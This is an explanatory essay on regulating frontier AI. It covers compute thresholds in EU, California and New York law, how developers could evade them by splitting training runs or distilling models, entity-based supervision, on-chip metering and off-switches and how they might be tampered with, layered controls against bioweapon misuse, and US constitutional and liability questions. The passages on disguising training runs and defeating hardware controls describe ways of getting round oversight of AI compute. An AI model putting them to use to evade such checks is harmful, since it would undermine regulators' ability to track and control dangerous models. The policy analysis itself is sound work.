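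Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a modifier who cannot find out how much compute the original model took uses a fixed figure instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the figures as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. For Company A's model the fixed figure is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, so B faces a limit 90 times lower than if A had published its total.

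California and New York have no one-third rule. Their laws add the computing power used in the original training run to that used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to AGORA's text of SB 53. If the example were ten times larger, A would use 9 × 10²⁵ operations and B would add 2 × 10²⁵. The finished model would pass the states' threshold of 10²⁶, but it is unclear whether B would have any duties. Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and B would have used only a fifth of it. If a court counted A's computing power toward B's total, anyone who adjusted a published frontier model on a single chip would become a frontier developer.

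In the amended text published by the New York State Senate, the definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that planned a split together might count as one person. But while the law on cash deposits makes it an offence to split deposits to stay under a threshold, neither state made it an offence to split a project for that purpose.

New York's first RAISE Act also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). This addressed a loophole that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, in which a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model that stays below it.

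The RAISE Act's distillation clause would have done little about a company that distils a competitor's model. The Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a newcomer that spent $6 million training one student model would have been exempt. The clause's $5 million floor also left out cheap distillation. The s1 experiment used about seven chip-hours, or $14 at $2 an hour, whereas a run as long as DeepSeek-V3's would have cost about $5.6 million. The student also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its teacher. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a forum post, asked how often a company would make a student that met both the spending and capability conditions.

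The clause is no longer law, since the amendment of March 2026 replaced the whole article. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Governor Hochul's objection that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Under the amended Act, a large developer that keeps its teacher model private must still send summaries of the risks of using it internally to the state, but it does not have to publish a report on a student model that stays below 10²⁶.

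Lawmakers who regulate by total compute must also decide which compute counts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asks whether the total should include work that a developer repeats after a run fails. A model that keeps learning after its release is even harder to handle, because a rule that counted all its use as training would cover far too much. A covered model might also help discover a better design, and a new model built on that design could need little compute of its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer such questions differently, so that one state regulates a model and its neighbour does not.

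### Judging what a model can do

A test of the finished model's abilities is harder to evade by splitting, because it does not matter who trained the model or in how many stages. The European Commission can designate a model whose capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models". Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has wide discretion in applying that phrase, whose meaning will change as models improve. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists seven criteria for designation but does not weight them. They include the model's size, training compute, benchmark results and number of business users.

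ATF's test for whether someone can "readily" finish a receiver has the same structure, and Judge O'Connor held it unconstitutionally vague. The European version is less open to that objection because the Commission tells the provider when it designates a model, and the provider can contest the decision. A seller of gun parts who never sent ATF a sample may not learn that the agency considers a part a receiver until prosecutors bring charges. Designation takes time, however, and a developer may publish the weights before the Commission decides.

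California and New York leave much of the judgement to the developers. A large developer must set its own thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, publish them and follow its plan, and the state can fine it for breaking that plan. The developer cannot complain that a standard it wrote itself was unclear. But a careless developer can write a lenient one. The first version of New York's law imposed an outside standard by forbidding any release that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley lists this ban among the provisions that the amendment removed.

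Someone also has to keep the definitions current. New York lets its Department of Financial Services write further rules. An earlier draft of California's law would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy Committee, legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations in response to opponents. The legislature must therefore pass a new law each time it wants to change which developers are covered. This is slow, but it prevents an agency from widening its own authority.

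A duty triggered by dangerous abilities also gives developers a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public relies on the large developers to find out what their models can do. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by basing the requirement to test on something else, such as compute or spending, and using the results to decide which further duties apply.

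### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using spending to decide who the rules cover. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Once a company qualifies, the law can cover all its risky activities, including how it guards secrets and checks its staff.

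Ball and Ramakrishnan compare two ways of regulating risky products. A drug maker's actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs one by one. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because developers constantly change their models and a flaw in one system can spread to others the company builds.

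Supervising the company rather than each model deals well with a developer that divides its own work among many small models, each below a compute threshold. The regulator can also look at models in combination, which matters because a developer could keep dangerous biological knowledge in a weak model and the ability to act independently in a stronger one, and combine them when needed. Nor does the regulator need to decide when an updated model has become a new one.

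The company might instead split into subsidiaries, each with a research budget below $1 billion. Courts and regulators already know this tactic. Banking law takes into account who controls a group of companies, and judges in other fields sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier and expect any such split to be obvious. California and New York already count affiliates' revenue together. Revenue is a worse measure than spending, though, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet would escape the heavier duties.

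None of these doctrines covers unrelated parties, who can still divide an AI project between them. The s1 researchers combined Alibaba's published weights with answers from a Google model, and no court would treat the researchers, Alibaba and Google as one enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier can help someone build a biological weapon, and that they have no very good answer. They recommend heavy investment in defences because strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement.

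Foreign developers are also hard to regulate. New York bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its major owners and paid its share of the regulator's costs. That gives the state power over a company that sells to New Yorkers. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its model weights and has no American office would lose much less from such a ban, and American officials would struggle to check what it spends.

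### Building limits into the chips

All of these rules depend on figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have not set up an independent way to verify these figures. The paper examines 20 mechanisms, several of which would collect the evidence from the hardware itself.

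One design would put thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Each circuit would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the circuit would block the part of the chip it guards until a regulator sends a new licence with a valid digital signature. Each circuit needs at most 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

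Metering of this kind would help against a developer who spreads one training run over many data centres, since the regulator could add up the readings from all of them. The regulator would still need to know which readings came from the same run. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that a developer could disguise the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open language model, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

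Other mechanisms would check where a chip is or what it has done. A server can estimate a chip's rough location from how quickly the chip responds. If the response arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. In a proof of training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, and an inspector repeats a sample of the training steps to check whether they lead from one copy to the next.

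| Mechanism | Readiness | Where Ansari thinks it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | One country's own rules |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | One country's own rules |
| Checks on a chip's location | Near-term | Agreements between two states |
| Inspections of data centres | Usable now | Treaties among many states |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research | Treaties among many states |
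| Proof of training | Needs research | Treaties among many states |
| Off-switches on the chip | Needs research | Treaties among many states |
| Approval of each large run by several governments | Speculative | Treaties among many states |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature. Inspections are the exception, but inspectors cannot watch a data centre continuously. Some of the usable tools have also had easy tests. For example, software has recognised AI training from a data centre's activity with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

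Developing the on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years. Replacing enough of the chips already in use, which would have no meter, would take another four. Work that began now would therefore take effect between 2032 and 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic case, the supply chain stays concentrated enough for governments to require such chips until about 2032, and in the optimistic case until about 2036.

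A government that possesses the chips could also open and rewire them in a state laboratory, but only one at a time, so altering thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari considers a flaw planted during manufacture more dangerous because it would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, instead of unbreakable hardware.

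The political objections are at least as serious. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a device for inspecting computations would be a government-mandated security hole, and at worst would let the government watch all AI computing on the chips that contain it. Ball notes that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through the systems that the law requires for police wiretaps. Whoever held the keys to the off-switches could also disable another country's data centres, a power the IAEA has never had over reactors. Licences that need the consent of several governments would spread that power, but nobody has built a prototype of such a system.

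### How much do extra layers help?

Chatham House and others recommend using several controls at once, because an evader would have to get past all of them. Suppose three checks each stop 80 percent of attempts. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the share that gets through is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If the same trick defeats all three, 20 percent get through, the same as with one check.

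Most real cases lie in between. Suppose ten of every 100 attempts use a trick that beats all three checks, and each check also misses ten of the other 90 for unrelated reasons. Each check alone still stops 80 percent of attempts. Of the 90 attempts without the trick, only about 90 × (1/9)³, or 0.1, get past all three checks. In total, about 10.1 percent of attempts get through, nearly thirteen times the 0.8 percent for independent checks. Even at 0.8 percent per attempt, someone who can try 100 times without getting caught has a 55 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

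Whether AI controls are independent therefore depends on how people evade them. The entries below are judgements about a small group that wants help with a biological weapon. The last column covers companies that make synthetic DNA and check orders for dangerous sequences.

| Method of evasion | Chip controls | Compute thresholds | Guarded weights | API checks | DNA-order screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
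| Downloading an open model | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Unaffected |
| Distilling another company's model | Weakened | Fail | Fail | Weakened | Unaffected |
| Training more efficiently | Weakened | Fail | Weakened | Weakened | Unaffected |
| Buying through a front company | Weakened | Unaffected | Unaffected | Weakened | Weakened |

An open model with the needed ability defeats the first four controls together, so stacking them gives a government little more than one layer of protection against this group. The same front company may likewise pass identity checks at the chip seller, the cloud company and the API provider. DNA screening has mostly different weaknesses because it checks a physical order, not the software behind it. Money spent on another control like it should reduce the risk more than a fourth check on API accounts.

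The same reasoning applies to institutions. Ansari proposes building domestic rules first, then agreements between pairs of states, then a treaty. If three regulators all rely on one company's report of its own compute, a false report would mislead all three.

### What American courts may allow

Stronger rules face constitutional limits in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, studied two strict policies: requiring developers to get a government licence before releasing a model, and imposing secrecy rules on AI research like those for nuclear research. They expect courts to accept licensing more readily than secrecy rules.

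Mark and Scher's analysis draws on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A trial court held that the First Amendment protected Bernstein's code as speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the form of a program meant for machines rather than human readers, and its decision never became binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Their argument is plausible, since nobody reads weights to learn an author's ideas, but the Third Circuit avoided a similar question about files for 3D-printed guns this year.

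Even if weights count as speech, Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a licensing scheme with proper procedures for appeal. To ban publishing research, the government would have to meet a much harder test and show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law, since the Supreme Court does not let agencies decide questions of great importance without clear authority. It is tempting to use an old law instead, as the Commerce Department did in June when it based its order to Anthropic on a 2018 export law. Mark and Scher worry, however, that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

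Milder laws could face challenges too. The law firm Alston & Bird observes that California requires companies to disclose information they traditionally keep internal, such as their own risk assessments, and that this raises First Amendment questions. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, as a presidential order had called for. The White House has also urged Congress to override them.

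### Rules on use, private certification and lawsuits

A law that punished harmful uses of AI would apply no matter how anyone had divided the training. Fraud and many other harmful uses are already crimes. But a law that regulates uses in advance to prevent harm imposes duties on a huge number of people. Texas' HB 1709, for example, was a 2025 bill about AI in decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it could plausibly have required a small business to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

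Ball's own alternative is voluntary. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that meet a high standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Several bodies would compete, and Ball expects them to adapt faster than a government agency could. The plan includes safeguards against certifiers attracting clients by being lenient. The scheme can only cover developers that choose to join, and protection from American lawsuits gives a foreign laboratory that is hard to sue little reason to do so.

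Developers already face some liability under ordinary tort law, which lets injured people sue those who carelessly harm them. A seller cannot design a product to fall just outside a duty to take reasonable care, because the court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Liability is therefore harder to evade by splitting than any numerical threshold, at least when the victim can identify the companies involved.

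Ball argues that liability lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI development. Most cases settle, so they teach other companies little, and only about half the money paid goes to victims. Courts do not hold a telephone company responsible when a customer uses its lines for fraud, and Ball thinks developers of general-purpose AI models deserve similar treatment. That comparison is weaker for a developer who knows that its model can help someone make a weapon and releases it without safeguards. For the worst outcomes, the main problem is that a lawsuit comes after the harm. No developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a small group that used a downloaded model to start one probably could not either.
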